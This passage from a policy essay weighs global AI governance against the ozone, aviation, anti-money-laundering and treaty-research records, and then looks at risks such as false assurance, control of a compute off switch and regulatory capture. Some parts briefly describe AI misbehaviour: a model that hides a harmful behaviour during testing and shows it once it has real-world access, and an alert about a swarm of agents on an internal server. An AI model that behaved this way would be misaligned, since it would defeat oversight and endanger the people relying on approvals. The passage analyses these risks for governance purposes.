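To find the source of the CFC-11, researchers needed stations close enough to catch the pollution before it mixed with the rest of the air. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined measurements from one station in South Korea and one in Japan with weather models to trace where the polluted air had come from. The increase came mainly from in and around the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It was about 7,000 tonnes a year, or at least 40–60% of the global rise, according to the scientists' account in Dialogue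 Earth. Journalists and environmental investigators had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11.

China inspected its factories in late 2018 and 2019 and tightened enforcement. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that global emissions fell by 26% in one year to 52,000 tonnes, about their level before the increase. Increased enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall, which came before the pandemic. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline, give or take 30 percentage points. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) confirmed the regional fall with measurements from the two nearby stations.

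China's inspectors had found far too little production to explain the emissions. Without the air measurements, the problem would have seemed negligible. Nobody has identified where the rest of the increase came from, because no monitoring station was close enough.

The first published warning came about five years after the extra emissions began, and emissions came down in little more than a year after that. The damage was modest because the violation was small compared with past emissions. The unreported production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to foam and equipment, which will leak it for decades. If the production has stopped, this will add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere.

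The members have been slow to close the gaps. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November, members discussed building stations in poorly covered regions but couldn't agree on how host countries would run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, because the amount in the air doesn't match what countries report. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* estimates that eastern China's emissions fell by 30% between 2018 and 2023 but were still 5,600 tonnes a year. The members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily.

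### Whether AI has substitutes, or an atmosphere

Most customers don't need a model with dangerous abilities. A hospital that wants help with paperwork loses nothing if the model can't design a virus, so a developer can often sell a safer substitute. A substitute won't satisfy a government that wants a decisive cyberweapon or a company that wants AI to take over its research, because the dangerous ability is what they want. The ozone treaty is therefore a good precedent for removing hazardous abilities from commercial models, but not for stopping a race to develop them.

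CFC-11 also spreads around the world, so a scientist in Hawaii can measure a violation in Shandong without anyone's permission. Hidden training produces heat and uses electricity, but those traces stay near the data centre, where a government can keep foreigners away. Even if AI had an equivalent to air samples, a five-year delay would be far too long. Developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time, and a single secret model might do enormous harm, whereas no single batch of CFC-11 could.

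### Who may land

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets standards for areas including pilots' licences, maintenance and air traffic control. Its Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of members object within three months. A country that can't or won't comply may file a "difference", but other countries may eventually refuse to approve its airlines, according to Microsoft's study of global institutions.

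ICAO audits governments, not airlines. It checks whether a country has the necessary laws and whether its regulator oversees airlines properly. It publishes any significant safety concern, but it can't fine anyone or close an airport.

Countries with large markets impose the penalty. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign regulators in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. It rates countries Category 1 if they meet ICAO's standards and Category 2 if they don't. The European Union bars individual airlines with serious safety problems.

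The FAA withdrew Mexico's Category 1 safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add any, and American airlines couldn't sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names. Even with both governments cooperating and the FAA giving Mexico's regulator technical help, Mexico didn't regain the rating until September 2023, 28 months later. A mild penalty like this is easier to impose on an important neighbour than a complete ban, which would strand passengers and anger American businesses.

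### Crashes and near misses

Under ICAO's rules, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each take part. Investigators try to prevent another crash and leave blame to the courts. They also have flight recorders, which the crew can't rewrite. METR had no legal right to investigate OpenAI and no records as reliable as these.

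Airlines can also learn from near misses, which reveal hazards without killing anyone. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction, descended too early on the way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

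The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty even if it learns of the violation some other way. Crimes and accidents are excluded. NASA has received more than two million reports.

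AI companies could report precursor signals to a neutral body in the same way, and the alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 is the kind of event they should report. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly similar routes but only a few companies train frontier models. A competitor could often guess which company had reported a swarm of agents on an internal server. The protection would therefore have to come mainly from a rule against using the report as evidence.

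### Why flying became safer

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 how likely an airline passenger was to die in a crash or attack.

| Period | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 1 per 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million |

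Flying became about 39 times safer, and ICAO deserves only part of the credit. Engines became more reliable, simulators let pilots practise emergencies, and new cockpit alarms warned crews when they were about to hit the ground. Airlines and manufacturers also had strong commercial reasons to buy and build safer aircraft, since passengers avoid airlines that crash. ICAO's own effect is hard to measure because nearly every country belongs to it and it has existed since the 1940s, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

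The differences between countries are more informative. Barnett and Reig Torra found that in 2018–2022 the risk was about 36 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest. Airlines in both groups fly Boeing and Airbus jets, and both groups have accepted the same ICAO standards, so neither better aircraft nor adopting the rules can be the whole explanation. Poorer airports, older fleets and difficult terrain account for some of the gap, but how well regulators and airlines apply the standards probably explains much of it. That is an argument for audits and for the FAA's pressure, although nobody seems to have isolated the effect of either on accidents.

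The Boeing 737 MAX shows how aviation certification can fail when countries rely on each other's approvals. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and other regulators largely accepted the American certificate. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. If countries accept one institute's test of an AI model without being able to repeat it, they could likewise all rely on the same wrong result.

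Restricting market access achieved much of what ICAO couldn't, and AI has a partial equivalent. Europe and the United States can require developers to meet their rules before selling there. But a sales ban protects less against AI than a landing ban does against unsafe aircraft, because a model barred from sale in New York can still help someone attack hospitals there. Airlines also lose business when their passengers die, whereas most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have been the AI developer's customers.

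### Blacklists for dirty money

Money laundering means hiding the criminal origin of money, for example by passing drug profits through a company with a secret owner. In 1989 the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight it. The FATF's 40 recommendations for countries include making laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify customers and report suspicious payments. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the recommendations, mostly through regional bodies.

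In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries read a country's laws, visit it and interview officials and banks. They then grade it separately on technical compliance, which mostly means having the right laws and powers, and on effectiveness in 11 areas, such as whether prosecutors win convictions for money laundering. The FATF introduced the effectiveness grades in 2013.

The FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", where Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea in October 2022. The FATF itself can't punish countries on the grey list, but banks do, because payments involving those countries take longer to check and could get the banks into trouble with their own regulators.

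Being listed by the FATF leads countries to change their laws. The FATF listed 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001, and had removed all of them by 2006 after they passed reforms. The political scientist Julia Morse found that countries listed after 2010 made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable countries that weren't listed. She credits pressure from banks and investors more than diplomatic embarrassment.

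The effect on capital is less certain. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. A 2016 study of bank payment data by Matthew Collin and colleagues found up to 10% fewer incoming payments but no change in outgoing ones, and some other research finds no clear effect. Countries on the list often have other problems that deter investors, so the larger estimates may partly reflect those problems.

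### Good laws and laundered money

By 2022, 76% of the countries the FATF had assessed had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But the FATF's own figures show that implementing the recommendations can achieve little in practice. About half of the countries had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% did so effectively.

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the company rules by posing as consultants. They sent more than 7,000 emails to firms in over 180 countries, asking to set up a company that couldn't be traced to them. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification, and about a fifth asked for no photo identification. Mentioning the international rules in the email didn't make firms more likely to follow them.

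Firms in tax havens obeyed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Some of those havens, including the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, had been on the first blacklist, so blacklisting may have changed behaviour there as well as laws. The United States has never been blacklisted, although evaluators gave it the lowest grade for the transparency of company ownership in 2016. It later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, then exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

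Most criminal money still gets past anti-money-laundering controls. The United Nations estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized perhaps 0.2% of it. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014.

These figures don't prove that the regime has had no effect. Seizures don't show how many crimes it deterred, and nobody can measure laundering well enough to say whether it has risen or fallen. But if 30 years of rules had made laundering much harder, there should be clearer evidence by now. The most likely reason for the weak results is that governments trying to leave the grey list start with what evaluators can easily check, such as laws, while the results depend on the work of thousands of bank clerks, investigators and prosecutors.

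Countries could also comply with an AI regime only on paper. A country could found a safety institute, copy an evaluation standard into law and set up an incident office, but give the institute too few chips to test a frontier model. It would score the same on a checklist as a country whose testers find dangerous models.

A public list of such countries might still be useful, because cloud companies, chip sellers and insurers would have good reason to be cautious about a small listed country, as banks are about countries the FATF lists. But these companies could hardly avoid doing business with the United States or China, and the FATF's treatment of American shell companies suggests that neither country would be listed anyway.

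Evaluators could at least copy the shell-company experiment instead of relying on laws and interviews. They could try to rent 10,000 chips under false names, ask a restricted model for help with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, or send an incident office a realistic alert on a Friday night and measure how long the office takes to warn others.

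## What studies across many treaties show, and how far they apply to AI

The record of a single regime can't show what its members would have done without it. Political scientists have tried to get around this by comparing many countries and treaties, but three difficulties remain. Countries choose which treaties to join, so members may have differed from non-members before they signed. Other causes act at the same time, as better engines and simulators did while aviation rules were spreading. And members may comply only because a treaty requires little of them.

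Because countries choose whether to join a treaty, one that changes nothing can appear to have a large effect. Suppose a treaty obliges countries to make developers test new models. Of 100 countries, 50 already do this and 50 don't. Forty of the countries that already require tests join, and so do ten of those that don't, perhaps for the prestige. If the treaty changes nothing, 80% of members and 20% of non-members require tests. A researcher who compared the two groups would attribute the difference of 60 percentage points to the treaty, though all of it is a selection effect. If the treaty instead leads five of the ten members that didn't require tests to start requiring them, the gap grows to 70 points, of which the treaty caused only 10.

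### Agreements that require little

By the early 1990s, several scholars had concluded that states generally keep their agreements, even though violations were rarely punished. These scholars attributed violations to unclear wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and recommended helping states comply instead of penalizing them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that good compliance is poor evidence that treaties don't need enforcement, because governments choose which treaties to write. They compared this mistake to a school board member counting wrong notes at concerts and concluding that cutting orchestra rehearsals by 75% did no harm, when the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music.

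Compliance figures don't measure an agreement's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A shallow agreement can have perfect compliance and no effect. In Downs and colleagues' model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Either can gain by cheating, but the other then punishes it by raising its own tariffs for a while. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut. But as the cut deepens, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of keeping the agreement, and even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

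Even full compliance with the Seoul commitments would be weak evidence that companies would obey a cap on training runs. Publishing a safety framework, as the commitments require, changes little for a company that was going to write one anyway, whereas a cap would require every leading developer to change its plans substantially.

The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise are still right that a lack of capacity can prevent compliance. A safety institute with too few chips to test a frontier model needs more chips, and a fine would make the shortage worse. Depth is also hard to measure, as Downs and colleagues concede, because it requires estimating what states would have done without the treaty.

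### Does a treaty constrain its members or select them?

The best-known dispute about selection is about a rule on international payments. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise to let residents pay foreigners for imports and other current transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that accepting Article VIII made countries up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict such payments.

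Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, points out that much of the change came before countries signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before signing. The IMF usually urged a member to sign only once it had reduced or lifted its restrictions, so a signature partly certified a reform that had already happened.

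A government that favors open markets is more likely both to sign and to comply, but nobody can measure that preference directly. When von Stein added a statistical correction for such hidden traits, the estimated effect fell to about 13 points. She concluded that the treaty mostly screened for countries that would have complied anyway and did little to constrain them.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both. Breaking a formal promise damages a government's reputation. The risk of that damage discourages governments that don't expect to comply from signing, and helps deter those that do sign from cheating later. Some governments may even lift restrictions early so that they can sign, in which case the treaty caused part of the change that came before they signed.

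They also found that selection explained little of the drop from 27 points to 13. For countries a year past their last restriction, von Stein's model estimated 13 points with the correction for hidden traits and 16 without it. Most of the drop came from other choices, such as how the model handled time.

Simmons and Hopkins then paired new signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed, much as the 2016 study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. They matched on recent restrictions, openness to foreign capital, trade-treaty membership and other measures, and found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. A year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a wide 95% range of 4 to 43 points.

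I think Simmons and Hopkins have the better case that the rule had some effect. Even on their smallest estimates, a country that had restricted payments the year before had a 24% chance of doing so again if it hadn't signed, compared with 11% if it had. But there may still be unmeasured differences between countries that signed and those that didn't, as in the nuclear study. A government's intentions about a secret AI project would probably be harder to measure than its views on currency.

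Hidden differences can make a treaty appear to have effects where none is plausible. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) added membership of the world trade system as a possible cause to 94 statistical models from 16 studies of subjects with little connection to trade, such as torture and literacy. Membership had a statistically significant "effect" in about 34% of the models, compared with the 10% or so expected by chance. A treaty on trade in endangered species produced similarly high rates, and appeared to cut the probability of political instability by 43%. The usual statistical remedies didn't solve the problem, and some created false results where there had been none.

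### The 2022 synthesis

The broadest attempt to combine this research is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties between more than two countries, found 224, and pooled the 82 of higher quality. Their published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed planned comparisons by policy area, enforcement, number of countries and study design, which makes it harder to pick out whichever comparison looks interesting afterwards.

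The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so Hoffman's team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error). A study that found an 8-point fall in child labour with a standard error of 4 points would score 2, about the level that researchers call significant. A 1-point fall with a standard error of half a point would also score 2, so the scores are better at showing whether treaties had a detectable effect than how large it was.

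Poirier and Hoffman, two of the team, report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their aims. The table also gives the number of treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, as reported in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Policy area | Overall result | Treaties with enforcement |
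|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Consistent intended effects | 9 of 20 |
| Environment | No measurable effect | 2 of 5 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | No measurable effect | 0 of 28 |

Oddly, the main trade agreement was associated with less child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is, because the worst governments are among the most eager to join. In Chaudoin and colleagues' test, trade membership appeared to affect many unrelated outcomes, so the trade agreement's child-labour result deserves less confidence than its results on trade.

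Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

That claim is too strong for the evidence. According to Down To Earth's figures, only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement, and both were environmental, so something else about those two could explain the result. Governments may also accept penalties mainly in agreements they already expect to keep. Still, the finding fits Downs and colleagues' theory, and lost trade was an important penalty in the ozone and aviation regimes too. The finding doesn't make inspections pointless, because a breach has to be detected before anyone can punish it.

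Treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to do better, perhaps because each extra country weakens the text before agreeing to it. This is mildly encouraging for a deal between the United States and China. But the successful forums were economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from their size and how much from their subject.

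Studies also found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing. According to Hoffman, effects were much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty came into force. He and Poirier think the social pressure of negotiating and signing matters more than the later legal duty. Von Stein's figures suggest another explanation, that governments sign when they have already begun to change.

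A treaty with no measurable effect may still have had some effect. Down To Earth's counts cover 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, few of which have been rigorously studied.

### How frontier AI differs from trade

Trade is the area where the synthesis found success, so it makes a useful comparison.

| | Trade treaties | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | A tariff limit can stay useful for decades | A compute threshold may need revising every year or two |
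| Number of actors | Well over 100 governments | Two governments and a few companies matter most, for now |
| Visibility of breaches | Exporters notice a new tariff quickly | Hidden training and copied weights leave few public traces |
| Gain from cheating | Limited, and others can retaliate in kind | Possibly lasting military or commercial dominance |
| Role of private firms | Firms hurt by a breach press their governments to act | Firms make the main decisions and often gain from secrecy |
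| A single failure | Tolerable and usually reversible | Possibly irreversible |

Only the small number of actors favours an AI agreement, and that number may grow. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of the wartime atomic bomb project, where Soviet spies got past very tight security. Ord expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak in a similar way, which would keep rival teams close behind the leader. An agreement would also have to restrain each team that caught up.

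A treaty normally binds governments, which then have to control their companies. EU regulations, however, bind private companies directly, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains. Most countries have no equivalent, so a global agreement would depend on how well each member supervised its own developers.

The comparison with trade is discouraging for limits on training, but much less so for shared test methods, because there is little to gain from cheating and testers can repeat a bad test.

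### When the average improves and the catastrophe still happens

Most of these studies estimate average effects. If a trade treaty leads most members to cut tariffs, people in those countries benefit even if one member cheats. With catastrophic AI risk, a single country that cheats may determine the outcome for everyone.

A treaty that most developers obey can leave more risk than one that only the most dangerous developer obeys. In a hypothetical group of ten frontier developers, nine are fairly careful and each has a 0.5% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, while the tenth is reckless and has a 5% chance. If these chances are independent, the world has a 62% chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years. If the nine careful developers comply with a treaty and eliminate their risk entirely, but the reckless one ignores it, compliance is 90% and the chance of a catastrophe over ten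 years is still 40%. If the treaty instead stopped only the reckless developer, compliance would be 10% and the chance would be 36%.

I made these numbers up, but the pattern is plausible because the developers that are easiest to persuade are often those that were already careful. A fall from 62% to 40% would still be a large benefit. The nuclear treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear states, though it didn't stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. The world has so far survived that failure but might not survive a comparable one with AI.

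Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the treaty had helped. In the example, the chance of ten such years is 38% with no treaty and 60% if the nine careful developers comply.

### Evidence that would count now

AI treaties have very little track record to study. Golpayegani and colleagues collected 13 documents on AI that supranational bodies issued between 2018 and 2025, and the EU's AI Act was the only regulation among them. No country had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention as of March 2026. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics isn't binding, and 193 countries support it, so there are almost no other countries to compare them with.

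The most direct evidence would be a release decision that changed because of an outside test. To show this, a company would have to record its planned launch date and safeguards before testing began, so that others could compare the plan with what the company did after testers found a problem. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't qualify, because the company's own researchers raised the concerns. Testers would also have to publish the cases in which a company changed nothing, because successes alone can't show how often outside testing changes a decision.

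Researchers could also estimate a rule's effect by comparing places that have adopted it with places that haven't. New York's incident-reporting law takes effect in January 2027, and other places will adopt similar rules later or not at all. Suppose companies disclose 20% of serious incidents everywhere, and the share then rises to 50% where a new rule applies and 40% elsewhere. The rule would account for 10 percentage points of the 30-point rise. Researchers would have to check that disclosure wasn't already rising faster in the places that adopted the rule. They would also need a way to find unreported incidents, because a rise in reports could mean either more honesty or more accidents. The same few companies operate almost everywhere, so a law in New York may change what they do in Texas, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

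Nobody can assign countries to treaties at random, but an inspectorate could randomly choose which data centres receive extra visits. If those data centres later made more accurate declarations than the others, the visits would be the likely reason, because the operators' character would not have affected which centres were chosen.

Verification exercises could measure detection directly. An independent team would hide training runs in a working data centre on randomly chosen days, and inspectors from another country would try to find them without knowing how many there were. Finding 20 out of 20 would show with 95% confidence that the inspectors catch at least 86% of such runs. To show that they catch at least 95%, they would have to find 59 out of 59. These results would cover only cheating at a site the inspectors were allowed to enter, so the team should also hide some runs at an undeclared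 site.

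## How global governance could add to the risk

The fifth premise of the argument for a global system is that the system removes more risk than it adds. This could be false even if every test and inspection works as designed. A system that makes most developers more careful might also make their customers less careful, give one government power over everyone's chips, or push the most dangerous project to a place inspectors can't reach.

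### Trusting an approved model too much

False assurance begins when a test fails to detect a harmful behavior in a model. A regulator approves the model because it passed, and a power company then gives it access that it would never have given an untested model. Once the model has that access, it behaves in the harmful way the test missed.

A new international test could increase the total risk of catastrophe if confidence in it leads developers to make more releases. Suppose developers make ten releases a year, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is just under 2%. If the test halves the risk of each release but developers make 20 comparable releases instead of ten, the annual chance is still just under 2%. With 30 releases, it rises to about 3%. A test that removed 90% of the risk of each release would still reduce the annual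 chance unless releases grew tenfold.

Confidence in a test can increase risk even if it doesn't lead companies to release more models. Suppose 1% of models have a catastrophic fault and a company's monitoring catches 80% of these in time, leaving a risk of 0.2% per model. A test then halves the share of faulty models to 0.5%, but the company trusts the test and cuts its monitoring, which now catches only half of the faults. The remaining risk is 0.25% per model, higher than before the test was introduced.

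*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, explains why approval might mislead people. Evaluators judge a model at a single moment and look mostly at its outputs, but its safety also depends on who has access to it and what safeguards surround it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can become the practical justification for deploying a system while missing the failures that matter most.

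Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change to a model's input within a stated limit will change its answer. *Position* (2025) points out that real attackers needn't stay within that limit, so the word "certified" can create a false sense of security. Aviation had a similar problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, when many regulators relied on one flawed American approval.

People would have to change their behaviour a lot to cancel the benefit of a test completely. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers with better safety equipment took more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, and they found no significant sign of riskier driving. But AI developers may respond more strongly than drivers did, because drivers can die in their own crashes, while a developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

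Separate bodies for testing and enforcement would help. An agency that has approved a model has a reason to play down later evidence against it, while a testing body that approves nothing can report the evidence without admitting a mistake. But both bodies would need scarce experts, and the officials making the decision wouldn't have watched the tests. Approvals could also expire after a fixed period or whenever the developer changes the model or its safeguards, but developers would then have to pay for repeated tests even of models that had caused no trouble.

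### Control of the off switch

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would prevent dangerous training runs by restricting access to compute. Whoever controlled it could also stop runs for other reasons.

A registry of every large data centre, combined with licences that chips need to keep working, could be abused. One powerful member could gain control of the licensing body by pressuring its staff or stealing its keys, then refuse licences to its rivals on the pretext of safety while continuing its own projects. Once it had the only advanced AI, its leaders could use that AI to identify opponents and prevent any challenge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a global government would face no competing states, so its constitution, enforced with the help of AI, could last an extremely long time.

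People who favour strict controls worry about this too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that centralised control of compute "poses a major risk of authoritarian control", and lists how to avoid this during a long moratorium as an open research question. Ansari also mentions the danger of governments suppressing academic and open-source research.

No international body has held this kind of power, so the evidence is indirect. The American order that cut off customers worldwide from two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how quickly one government can use such a power. The history of ICANN, the nonprofit that manages internet names and numbers, is more encouraging. An American agency appointed its first board, but Kerry and colleagues describe how the United States later gave up its connection to ICANN and the board became accountable to the internet's "stakeholders" instead.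 However, the agency had largely left ICANN alone anyway, and a government would give up far more by surrendering control of the world's AI chips.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe. Anyone predicting a catastrophe from concentration, it says, has to explain why the available ways of correcting abuse would fail. AI surveillance is a plausible reason they would fail, since it could stop people from organising against the abuse. But rejecting a global body wouldn't spread power evenly, because a few companies and two governments would still control most of the chips.

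One safeguard is to let the body check chips but not stop them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a verification-only design in which users always know what they are being asked to prove and can refuse an illegal demand. But inspectors who found a dangerous run would have to persuade the host government to stop it, and the run might finish first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes limiting national agencies' power to block models to four kinds of risk and adding protections against political favouritism. Such an agency could not block a model over a fifth kind of risk until lawmakers added it.

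If governments want a shared off switch, they could divide the keys among themselves. Suppose five governments each hold one key, and each independently has a 90% chance of approving a justified shutdown in time and a 10% chance of approving an abusive one.

| Keys needed | Chance that a justified shutdown works | Chance that an abusive shutdown works |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 41% |
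| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.05% |
| All 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three or four of the five keys looks much better than requiring one or all five. But allies often act together, and if three of the five governments always follow the same leader, a three-key rule gives that leader control of the switch. Countries without frontier firms would be useful keyholders because they have no AI company that would gain from a rival's shutdown. However, they may have fewer experts who can judge an emergency, and a larger country could pressure them.

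### Rules that suit the leading firms

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and it can happen without bribery. Officials who can't test a frontier model without the developer's help may ask the developer what to require, and the developer may suggest its existing procedures. Smaller rivals then have to pay for the same procedures, and some stop competing.

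The imbalance in resources makes this likely. Chatham House reports that the EU allocated €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. The digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November 2026 pacing plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially when each sells a single family of models. He says the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

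If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, a startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 40% of its revenue on it. Anthropic would spend about 0.03%, based on the $65 billion in annual revenue it was on course for in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*).

Sacks also objects to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts at about a hundredth of the training compute of leading models. In October, he had criticised Anthropic's draft bill for using the same threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

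Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge of regulatory capture in August. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer if the final law has such exemptions, but a 10²⁵ compute threshold alone would be a poor way to provide them.

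Sacks's example of small custom models is weaker. Businesses usually make these by fine-tuning an existing model, which takes far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold would cover them only if the law also counted the compute used to train the original model. Exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and alter until few guardrails remain.

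Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about the October draft. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

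Anthropic's head of federal affairs said a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, still considered it a bad sign that the company had offered this text as a starting point.

Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, since a law can burden hundreds of startups while almost never stopping a leading lab. The public could criticise this draft only because somebody leaked it.

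Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict European liability rules start on 9 December. Liability spares startups the cost of getting approval, but it couldn't cover the losses from a catastrophe.

Open appeals would make capture harder. A startup could publicly challenge a costly requirement, and a safety group or foreign government could challenge a lenient approval. Rost judges whether people are protected from arbitrary power by whether they can, in practice, challenge, review and override decisions. But the largest companies can afford the most lawyers. If a block stayed in force during an appeal, they couldn't launch a dangerous model while the case dragged on, though a company that was right would lose months of sales.

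Giving countries without frontier firms more say would also help, because they have no leading developer to protect. They have little say now. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven countries, the members of the G7, belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about 100 belonged to none. But including more countries would slow negotiations, and some might accept weaker safety rules in return for cheap access to models.

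### Work that moves or speeds up

A restriction may displace dangerous work instead of stopping it, because the developer moves to a country outside the agreement or a defence ministry takes over the project. The work then continues with fewer outside testers and no incident reports. For example, if a rule halves the risk from eight of ten equally risky projects, but the other two avoid the rule and become three times as risky, the total risk is the same as before.

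Chesterman expects companies to look for permissive countries, and cites American stem-cell research, which fell behind after a moratorium in 2001. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying precedent, because it grew after Moscow signed the ban on such weapons. The ban gave Moscow a strong reason to hide the work, though it may not have caused the growth.

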